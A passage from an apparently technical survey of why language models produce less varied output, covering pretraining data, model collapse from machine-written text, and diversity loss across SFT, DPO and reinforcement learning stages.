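In a separate experiment, Springer and colleagues kept pretraining the same and changed the SFT data. They used SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labeled by topic and kind of narrator. They drew sets of about 200,000 stories from it, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Other sets covered 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrator, such as a poet, a pedant or a cruel person. They trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on each set.

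After ordinary SFT, models wrote more varied stories when their training examples were more varied. The anchored models were much less sensitive to the number of topics, and the number of narrators made almost no difference to them. Because the training sets were the same size and came from the same source, these results are good evidence that narrow examples cause narrow output. Similarly, Skobelev and colleagues found that training on answers from many different people made their models' output more varied.

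Two other results point the same way. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more SFT examples. Under annotation-anchored training, both relationships reversed.

### Larger models before and after post-training

The same paper compares the published base and chat versions of two model families, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Stories became more varied with size in the base models and less varied in the chat models, so the gap widened. *NoveltyBench* had already found that larger chat models repeat themselves more, and the base model results show that this trend doesn't begin in pretraining.

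Springer and colleagues also tried prompts meant to increase variety. Some told the model to list ideas before writing, and others asked for 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories increased variety, but chat models still varied less than base models. Larger chat models still varied less than smaller ones, except that Llama's variety stayed about the same across sizes when the prompt asked for several stories.

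Their explanation is that a larger model can fit the SFT data more closely and therefore copies its narrow range more exactly. The models they trained support this only in part. Entropy after ordinary SFT was 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 at the three sizes, with no overall decline as size increased. Compared with the base model, SFT reduced entropy by 1.38 at the smallest size and by 1.83 and 1.68 at the two larger sizes. The published Llama and Qwen chat models also went through preference training, which could explain some of their steeper trend.

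Guo and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared stories across prompts. In Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, variety of meaning stayed about the same as size increased, while variety of wording rose. The two results are compatible because a large chat model can write different stories for different prompts and still write nearly the same story each time it gets the same prompt.

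### How reliable the story scores are

One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote the tags, labelled the stories and rated their quality, so its labels could favour stories built from its own kind of tags. Free-form one-word labels can also inflate entropy, since "quest" and "journey" count as different labels even if the stories have the same structure.

Springer and colleagues checked the labels with a second judge, GPT-5.4. The anchored 2.5-billion-parameter model was also more varied under GPT-5.4's labels at all five temperatures they report. At a temperature of 1, however, the gap was 0.71, half of the 1.42 under Qwen's labels. They didn't have GPT-5.4 label the base model's stories, so the figure of 85% is based only on Qwen's labels.

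Coherence is a bigger concern. The base model's high entropy comes partly from stories that are poor or off topic, so returning to that level is not purely a gain. The two anchored stories printed in the paper have obvious problems. One goes from a rise in crime to a decline in the medical field and then to cities that grew strange. The other introduces Amira, a woman who meets a stranger, then names the pair Mir Hussein and Abbey. The ordinary SFT stories next to them are conventional but easier to follow.

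The Qwen judge rated stories from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and interest, and by its ratings the anchored models were more varied at similar quality. Human readers might disagree. GPT-5.4's labels may also be unreliable. The anchored model's entropy, calculated from those labels, fell from 8.36 at a temperature of 0.9 to 6.80 at 1.1, although more random sampling should make stories more different. Perhaps GPT-5.4 gives incoherent stories the same vague labels.

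All the models were small and post-trained only with SFT. Preference training or reinforcement learning might undo the effect. A reward that applies to the whole output will also favour tags that tend to lead to high-scoring answers, unless developers find a way to exclude the tags from this training too.

Writing the tags took about three days on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, while pretraining the largest model took two. A developer could reuse the tags for models of any size, so tagging would take a smaller share of the total compute for larger models. But every tagged corpus also contains some text written by another model, which can itself affect diversity.

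### Filtering

No published study seems to vary the filtering, repetition or length of pretraining and then sample many answers to the same ordinary prompt to measure how much they differ in meaning. The closest study on filtering is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which describes small models pretrained from scratch on about 3.3 billion tokens, with and without removing unwanted text. One set of experiments targeted offensive language and another targeted personal information.

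The researchers drew 2,048 samples from each model without a prompt and computed the entropy of the words. Filtering lowered the entropy somewhat but didn't cause a collapse. The same was true of an alternative that kept all the text but marked each segment as good or bad, then sampled with the "good" mark. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that no longer writes insults or email addresses has fewer words to choose from. The study doesn't measure the effect of filtering for quality, which removes far more text from modern corpora.

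Guo and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered only for quality, wrote more varied stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo, whose developers also filtered for privacy and safety. These models differ in many other ways, so it would take an experiment to tell whether the filtering caused the difference. The mixture of sources may also matter. More than 80% of OLMo's pretraining data came from web pages and less than 0.3% from the books of Project Gutenberg, one of its few sources of fiction. Nobody has tested whether a larger share of fiction would make its stories more varied.

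### Repetition

Research on repeated text has mostly measured copying. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compares models trained on the same corpus with and without its duplicates. In 100,000 samples generated without a prompt, over 1% of the tokens from the model trained with duplicates belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. The share was about a tenth as large for the models trained without duplicates. The paper suggests that duplicates can also reduce diversity but doesn't measure this effect.

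*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that copying grows faster than the number of duplicates. If a passage appeared ten times as often in the training data, a model that matched the data perfectly would reproduce it ten times as often. Real models reproduced repeated passages more often than that, so they overproduced text that was already common. Copying also increased with model size and over the course of training.

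*Memory Dial* (2026) measured diversity, but it kept the data the same and varied a training setting that encourages memorisation. The researchers sampled ten continuations for each of eight prompts and calculated the proportion of distinct tokens each pair shared. The average overlap rose from 0.37 at the lowest setting to 0.53 at the highest. Some of this loss of diversity was an improvement, because many of the varied continuations at the lowest setting were wrong.

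Repeating useful data can improve coverage. Zhao and colleagues included TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times in the pretraining data. More passes led to higher pass@64 on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning didn't raise it further. The extra passes also gave TinyGSM a larger share of the mixture, so the benefit may have come from more training on relevant problems rather than from repetition itself.

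### Length of pretraining

Guo and colleagues tested OLMo throughout pretraining by having saved checkpoints continue stories. Variety of wording dropped sharply by the first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, then rose for the rest of the run. Variety of meaning increased early and soon levelled off, while variety of grammar fell early and then stayed within a narrow range. These scores again compare stories across prompts, so they don't measure whether repeated answers to one prompt became more or less alike.

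In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how long to pretrain a model that will answer each question many times. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. They compared 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters and gave each the same amount of compute for answering. The compute needed per answer is roughly proportional to model size, so a 37-million-parameter model could draw about 24 samples with the compute the largest model needed for one.

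Under these conditions, small models trained for a very long time did better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best of them had 37 million parameters and was trained on over 3,000 tokens per parameter. Its pass@k was 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best model trained by the usual rule. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though long training made the models somewhat harder to fine-tune.

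After very long pretraining, the small models were still varied enough to benefit from repeated sampling, at least on simple tasks. This doesn't show that longer training makes a model more varied, because the small models did better with many more samples, and the study didn't measure how different those samples were.

Training for too long might reduce coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, continued training on graph puzzles eventually lowered pass@N while the loss was still improving. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports something similar for models that control robots. The best checkpoint for a single attempt came late in pretraining, and the best checkpoint came earlier as the number of attempts increased. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models by measuring pass@k at many values of k on OLMo's saved checkpoints.

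## What machine-written text in the training data does to diversity

A growing share of the text available for pretraining comes from other language models. Developers add some of it on purpose, and some is in the web pages they collect. If chatbot text is less varied than human text, a model that learns from it could also produce less varied text. The clearest evidence comes from closed loops, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Far less is known about how real corpora, which mix machine-written and human text, affect the diversity of a model's samples.

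### How rare answers disappear

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.01, that answer will be missing from 100 samples 37% of the time. When it is missing, a successor that trains only on those samples and copies their frequencies will never produce it, and neither will later models trained the same way. If the answer happens to appear twice, the successor will give it with probability 0.02, and the next model will train on samples drawn with that new probability.

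| Generations | Chance that the answer is gone | Answers left, starting from 100 equally likely ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63 |
| 2 | 53% | 47 |
| 5 | 73% | 27 |
| 10 | 84% | 16 |

This process is not biased against rare answers. Averaged over many runs, the rare answer's probability stays at 0.01, because the few runs that still have it after ten generations give it a probability of about 0.06 each. But once an answer's probability reaches zero in a run, it stays there, so each run keeps losing answers until only one is left. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this end state total collapse.

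Larger samples move the problem to rarer answers. With 10,000 samples per generation, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 is about as likely to disappear as the one in the table. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse. Top-p sampling adds bias because it removes unlikely tokens in every round instead of leaving their loss to chance.

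### Keeping the original data

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they found rare events vanish first. In late collapse, the output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that new text usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. Models trained on the original data together with all the machine-written text so far did not collapse. The original texts keep rare answers in the data. If one of 100 human texts contains the rare answer and each of ten generations adds 100 more texts, at least one in 1,100 texts still contains it. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the total, so chance changes the probabilities less with each generation.

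The reply defines collapse as test error that grows without limit and lists concentration on a few modes as a separate phenomenon. A model could therefore avoid collapse in this sense and still lose variety. Later work also disputes how much the old data protects the model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays the decay. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

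*Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, puts the harmful share at around 1%. These figures are not thresholds for losing variety. Suppose a rare answer has a probability of 0.01 in human text. If 1% of the corpus is machine-written and never contains that answer, the answer's probability falls to 0.0099. More data with the same mixture can't correct that error, but no user would notice it. If half of every new corpus is fresh human text, a model that fits its data well keeps the answer at 0.005 or above, however many generations pass.

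Human text also makes a large difference in experiments with mixtures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-parameter model generated training text for a student of the same size. A student trained only on this text had a loss of 4.07 on human text, while one trained on equal parts of human and machine text had a loss of 3.44, lower than the teacher's 3.71. Loss on human text rises when a model gives very low probability to things people write, so this is indirect evidence that the mixture did not damage coverage.

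Larger models decline slowly even when no human text is mixed into the training data. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, each on a billion tokens generated by the current model. The smaller model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text each sample started with. Its perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12. When it was trained instead on a billion tokens of real text from the mid-training mixture, its score rose to 60.6, so extra training alone didn't cause the decline.

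Nakamura and colleagues also measured the average embedding similarity within each machine-written corpus and found no consistent relationship with the test scores. They attribute the differences in scores to the quality of the text instead. When the smaller model wrote without any opening text, GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the model's text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. The researchers did not measure how much the models' answers to a single prompt varied.

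### Fewer words, used more evenly

Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. The loss of rare words and the weaker dominance of common ones both depended on the sampling method each generation used to write the next one's training text. The table compares the last model with the first, using the same sampler for both.

| Sampling of the training text | Different words | Order-2 effective number | Perplexity on human text |
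|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | −87% | × 0.54 | × 7.8 |
| Temperature 1 | −43% | × 1.9 | × 3.8 |
| Temperature 1.1 | +85% | × 29 | × 8.1 |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.8 | −95% | × 0.43 | × 22.4 |

All four models got worse at predicting human text, but by the order-2 effective number, two look less varied and two look more varied. The training temperature at which a loss of entropy becomes a gain differs for each order of entropy. The share of the most common word starts to fall at about 0.93, while the number of different words doesn't start to rise until about 1.03. Between those temperatures, the model uses fewer different words but uses them more evenly.

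At temperature 1, most of the apparent gain in entropy comes from function words. *The* fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of words, which may be a sign of broken grammar. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, entropy fell at all four orders tested.

By a single entropy measure, a model can appear to recover some diversity while it gets worse. With top-p at 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of order-2 entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits. But perplexity on human text rose to 37 times its starting value, compared with 12 times at temperature 1, and about 95% of the distinct words were still missing.

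In a separate comparison of four set-ups, the one that mixed 10% human text into each round held up best. Its perplexity rose only 1.6-fold, though it also trained for more steps. All these counts pool words from many different continuations, so they measure variety across a body of text rather than across repeated answers to one prompt.

### Several models that learn from each other

A new model trained on web text learns from the output of many older models, not only its own predecessor. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this slows the decay. They split a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2. After training, each model continued passages from its own part of the original text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided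 them equally among the models and trained the models on them. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured each model's perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text.

The best number of models grew with the number of rounds. A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first two or three rounds, because it was trained on all the real data instead of a share of it, but it then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 started badly and improved with time. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the single model deteriorated more, and 16 models did best over ten rounds.

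Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between groups. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

Part of the benefit may come from training each model on a smaller amount of bad data. In the main experiment, each of the 16 models trained on about 50,000 tokens per round, while a single model trained on 800,000. Hodel and West accept that smaller portions help once the text is poor, but they argue from further tests that this can't explain the whole difference. The models also generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling one. This removes most rare content in the first round, so the decay is probably faster than with ordinary sampling. When Hodel and West sampled at a temperature of 1, the single model improved slightly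 overall.

This study measures how well the models predict human text, not how much their answers vary. A group of models could keep low perplexity and still give users similar answers.

### Machine text that developers add on purpose

These closed loops show that training on a model's own output can destroy rare content when nothing replaces it. Synthetic pretraining data usually works differently, because developers often give the model a human-written document to rewrite, for example as a clearer explanation or a set of questions and answers. The facts and topics then come from the human text, and the model mainly narrows the wording.

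*Recycling the Web* (2025) counts the different two-word sequences in equal amounts of text. Raw web text had the most, followed closely by rewritten web pages. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of fine-tuning data, found that the vocabulary of human text grows much faster than that of machine-written text as the sample gets larger.

Models trained on such mixtures do better on standard tests. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), models trained on 10 billion tokens of rephrased text and 10 billion of web text scored 3.4 to 4.4 points above a web-text baseline of 45.5%, whichever family of models did the rephrasing. The paper also warns that returns diminish when the synthetic text is uniform in style. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), adding rephrased documents lowered a small model's loss on real text, although the rephrased text had a different distribution.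 *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains of about 5 points, far more than the variation between repeated runs, but concludes that original web text is still essential for common sense and linguistic variety.

None of these results measures how much a model's answers to one prompt differ. A benchmark score can rise even as the model comes to explain things in only one way, and a lower loss on human text makes a severe drop in coverage unlikely but doesn't rule out a milder one. A direct test would pretrain one model on a set of documents and another on a mixture of those documents and rephrased versions of them, then compare repeated samples from both. No published study seems to have done this.

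### Chatbot text on the web

Developers also collect machine-written text without meaning to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many pretraining corpora, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran automatic detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Sites with the fewest important links to them had a share of 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the best-connected sites.

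The machine-written share is higher among newer pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of new English-language websites were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives the same figure for pages in a July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release. All these figures are shares of pages, not of training tokens. Developers discard much of what they crawl, and their filters can change the share. Filters that favour well-connected or educational sites would lower it, while filters that favour fluent prose might raise it.

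Dolezal and colleagues found that the machine-written pages were somewhat more alike in meaning than other pages, with an average embedding similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. That is a third higher, but both numbers are close to zero because the pages cover unrelated subjects. The difference could also reflect what people use chatbots to write about. In months with more machine-written text, the sampled pages were significantly more alike in meaning but not in style.

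A rough calculation shows how the English share could affect a base model. Suppose a third of the relevant text is machine-written and never contains an answer that people give 1% of the time. The model's probability of giving that answer falls to about 0.67%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples falls from 63% to 49%. This is a real loss but far from collapse, and it would be smaller if chatbots sometimes gave the answer.

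The effect could be much larger for some prompts, because a model learns what follows each kind of text. A polite request followed by a helpful opening is rare in older human writing and common in chatbot transcripts, so the model may continue it as a chatbot would, even if chatbot text is a small part of the corpus. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found a pattern that fits this explanation when they had three base models complete metaphors about five topics. Every model gave its most uniform answers when "Sure! Happy to help." came before the request, and the Llama 3.1 8B base model then compared time to a river in 87% of samples.

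The Qwen3 base model gave similar answers with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-like text, though they did not examine any of the corpora. The cheerful opening might also just make conventional writing more likely, whether people or models wrote it, since three well-known metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect. Comparing otherwise identical base models pretrained on web text from before and after late 2022 would help separate these explanations.

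*Position* warns that detectors used to filter out machine-written text may misclassify unusual human language as machine output and remove it. Developers who use them to protect variety could then lose some of the rare writing that only people supply.

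## Diversity measured at successive stages of post-training

In theory, SFT trains a model to match the variety of its examples, while preference training and reinforcement learning reweight the answers the model already gives. Some developers publish the models they save between these stages, so researchers can measure each stage's effect. Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined RLHF in an early study. Skobelev and colleagues report that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among samples for one text and across texts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. Later studies also find that the loss of diversity depends on the task, and they disagree about which stage causes most of it.

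### Tasks that call for unpredictable answers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks that reward unpredictable answers. In the simplest one, a model had to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. All eleven answers are equally good, so a model that narrows its range of answers loses diversity without giving better ones. West and Potts compared Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's post-trained versions and with three versions from AI2's Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which also includes reinforcement learning. Each model gave 1,500 answers.

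The base models' number choices were closest to an even spread. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten times as far from an even spread, or more. They strongly favoured 7, Meta's version most and the SFT version least. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so post-training may have amplified a preference that began in pretraining. Models with 70 billion parameters were further from an even spread than those with 8 billion, even before post-training.

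The models also played two games against a program that used their next-move probabilities to play the best reply. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| 70-billion-parameter models | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
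| Full Tülu 3 | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the Tülu 3 models, SFT caused about half of the total loss of diversity in hide and seek and a third in rock, paper, scissors. DPO caused most of the rest, and the final stage changed little.

People then compared four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained ones. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem that people judged most original, but never the most pleasant one. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on them would favour pleasant poems over original ones. The comparison was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

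### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues followed variety through the stages in more detail. They used three lines of post-training that AI2 ran from the same Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
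- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three GPT models. The same two later stages followed.
- **RL-Zero** models come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. There are six of them, with different rewards and lengths of training.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested topics. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers as a percentage of the base model's.

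| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38 | 62 | – |
| After DPO | 34 | 39 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 38 | 34 | 93 |

SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line. The Instruct line started from a model that had already lost 62%, and a second round of SFT raised its diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, leaving a net loss of 38%. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, but by very different amounts. On algebra problems, the distance rose from 0.054 to 0.132, close to the base model's 0.146. On stories, it rose only from 0.240 to 0.276, compared with the base model's 0.540. DPO then removed most of the diversity the Instruct line had regained.

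The final models kept more variety on some tasks than on others. The Think model kept 62% of the base model's variety on geometry problems, 22% on questions about contested topics and 20% on one set of news summaries.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but most of them improved little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One model, trained for longer on code, improved greatly on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, solving 66.5% at the first attempt compared with the base model's 1.6%. Its correct programs were about as similar to each other (a distance of 0.124 on an embedding made for code) as the Think model's (0.126), and more similar than the base model's (0.168). Reinforcement learning without SFT may therefore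 preserve variety mainly where it has changed the model little.

### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance among only the correct answers on six tasks that a program can check, to separate the removal of wrong answers from correct answers becoming more similar. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in distance among correct answers by the drop among all answers, which roughly estimates how much of the lost diversity comes from correct answers becoming more similar.

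| | All answers | Correct answers | Share from narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about format | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

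The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for most tasks and 38% for MBPP. The table's values imply that narrowing accounts for 62% on MBPP, so the 38% may be the remaining share, which comes from removing wrong programs.

On five of the six tasks, more than half of the loss occurred among correct answers. The HumanEval result is the least certain because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems within 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs is based on at most 23 problems. On the other tasks, the method may overstate the loss of useful variety. A base model can reach the right answer and then continue with unrelated text, which the embedding would count as variety among correct answers.

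Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models write a larger number of distinct working programs. This is compatible with correct answers becoming less varied, since more of these models' programs work.

### Varied wording, similar stories

Measures of diversity in wording and meaning diverged most on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas. Between the base model and the final Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD), while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, chose the Think model's stories in 97% of comparisons, so readers may get better stories that closely resemble one another.

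The rise in lexical diversity probably comes partly from less repetition within stories. EAD pools the words of all 16 stories, so a base model that repeats a phrase within one story gets a lower score, even if its stories are all different. Low temperatures encourage such repetition. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1 instead of 0.6, its EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36. The post-trained models may therefore repeat themselves less within each story without their stories differing more from one another.

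### Switching off the reasoning

Reasoning before the answer could make answers alike by leading the model to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer immediately. If reasoning were the cause, this should have restored variety.

For most tasks it did not. Embedding distance stayed the same on GSM8K, and on contested topics it was 0.091 with reasoning and 0.102 without. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the sameness into the model's weights and that no task shows a recovery. Their detailed results for summaries contradict the second claim:

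| | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The summaries also got worse. The share that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from errors. The Think models were also trained to reason before answering, so a model trained to answer both with and without reasoning might behave differently.

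### Whether the training data decides

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the make-up of the training data determines where variety is lost. They suggest that the Think model learned from two teachers with similar habits, while the Instruct model learned from a broader set. The strongest evidence is that SFT raised variety in the Instruct line but lowered it with different data. Wrong answers don't explain the rise, because the distance among correct algebra answers also rose, from 0.051 to 0.110, almost the base model's 0.119.

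But the Instruct examples differed in more than the number of teachers. They also left out the reasoning and included calls to outside software. In addition, an Instruct answer has to contain its working, whereas Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, which left less text that could vary. Removing the reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because the Think model after SFT scored only 0.066 on algebra when it answered without reasoning, half the Instruct model's 0.132.

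The Instruct line started from the Think model, so we don't know how its examples would have affected the base model. A cleaner experiment would train the base model several times on the same prompts, with answers from two, four or eight teachers. Springer and colleagues similarly varied the range of story topics when they tested annotation-anchored training, and more varied examples led to more varied stories. In Olmo 3, however, the two lines ended at nearly the same level of diversity, so the data may have affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost.

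All these models are the same size and come from one family, and the comparison used a temperature of 0.6. The base model's average distance was 0.368 at its recommended setting, up from 0.323 in the comparison. That difference is small compared with the loss in SFT, but the post-trained models had no matching test at higher temperatures.

Guo and colleagues reached a different conclusion about an earlier OLMo model. SFT barely changed any of their diversity scores, while DPO made grammar less varied and wording more varied. Across all the model families they tested, post-trained versions had more varied wording than base models but less varied grammar and meaning, with the larger drop in grammar. Karouzos and colleagues see a conflict with their own SFT result, but both results can hold because Guo and colleagues compared answers to different prompts.

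### The branching factor

Embedding distances compare finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measured how many options a model has at each step. Their branching factor is the effective number of next tokens, averaged over an answer of N tokens with total entropy H:

B = exp(H / N)

A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2. Yang and colleagues estimated branching factors from 50 answers per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Post-trained models generally had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models, and at the start of an answer post-training could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2.

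Among Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. On open-ended tasks such as writing stories, model generation had the next largest effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's larger and more diverse training data explains this, but the two generations also differ in other ways.

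Stories generated by intermediate models show that no single post-training stage always reduces diversity the most. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. With 13 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another open project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new judgements on the model's latest answers preserved more diversity.

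The branching factor also declined as answers got longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from the model conditioning on its own text. Cao and colleagues instead found that entropy rose in long texts by base models. The sampling settings may explain the difference, because top-p at 0.9 removes the unlikely tokens that can make a text incoherent.

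These settings also affect the size of the gap. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31, and its Instruct version had 1.28. Even a low branching factor allows many different texts. At 1.2, a 200-token answer has effectively about 7 quadrillion possible token sequences. Those sequences may express one idea or many, depending on where in the text the choices occur, which the average doesn't show.

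### Opening words and chat templates

Yang and colleagues propose that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even a base model would have few likely continuations. To test this, they had the base model Llama 3 70B write answers, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell.

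This suggests that base models already learn the low-diversity continuations that chat models produce. Fortier and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a cheerful opening made base models' metaphors more alike. But the smaller model intervened where the base model was most uncertain, and that choice of where to intervene may have caused part of the drop in diversity. Opening words also can't easily explain all of the narrowing in Olmo 3, because stories and answers to contested questions lost so much variety of meaning.

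The chat template may have a similar effect. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun and colleagues present the same requests in several formats, including the full template with its special markers, the same layout with meaningless markers, and plain labels such as "User" without markers. For news articles, they compare how much the answers vary in length, number of sentences and share of content words. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as evidence that templates reduce diversity.

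Length and sentence counts describe an article's form, so they can't show whether two articles report the same events. The design is still useful for studies of training stages, because testing each chat model with and without its template would separate the template's effect from the effect of training.

### A loss that keeps more of the spread

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) gives two reasons why SFT makes a model's outputs less diverse. The model fits the dominant patterns in a small set of examples and neglects the rare ones, which the paper calls ignorance. It also loses some of the wider range it learned in pretraining, which the paper calls forgetting. The paper's Tempered Focal loss (TOFU) addresses both problems.

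To limit forgetting, TOFU computes cross-entropy on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. It makes this copy, p_β, by raising every probability to the power 1/β, with β between 0 and 1, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the sharpened copy matches the distribution of the examples, so the model's own distribution stays flatter than that of the examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this method gives the same updates as GEM, an earlier method for preserving diversity.

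To limit ignorance, TOFU follows focal loss in giving more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. It multiplies each update by a weight that depends on p, the probability of the actual token:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p

If γ is 2, the weight is 1.22 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.8. The loss for one token combines the two parts, with g treated as a constant when computing the gradient:

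Loss = −g(p) · β · ln p_β

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. A language model rated the quality of the new answers from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A lower Self-BLEU score means less overlap between answers.

| | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
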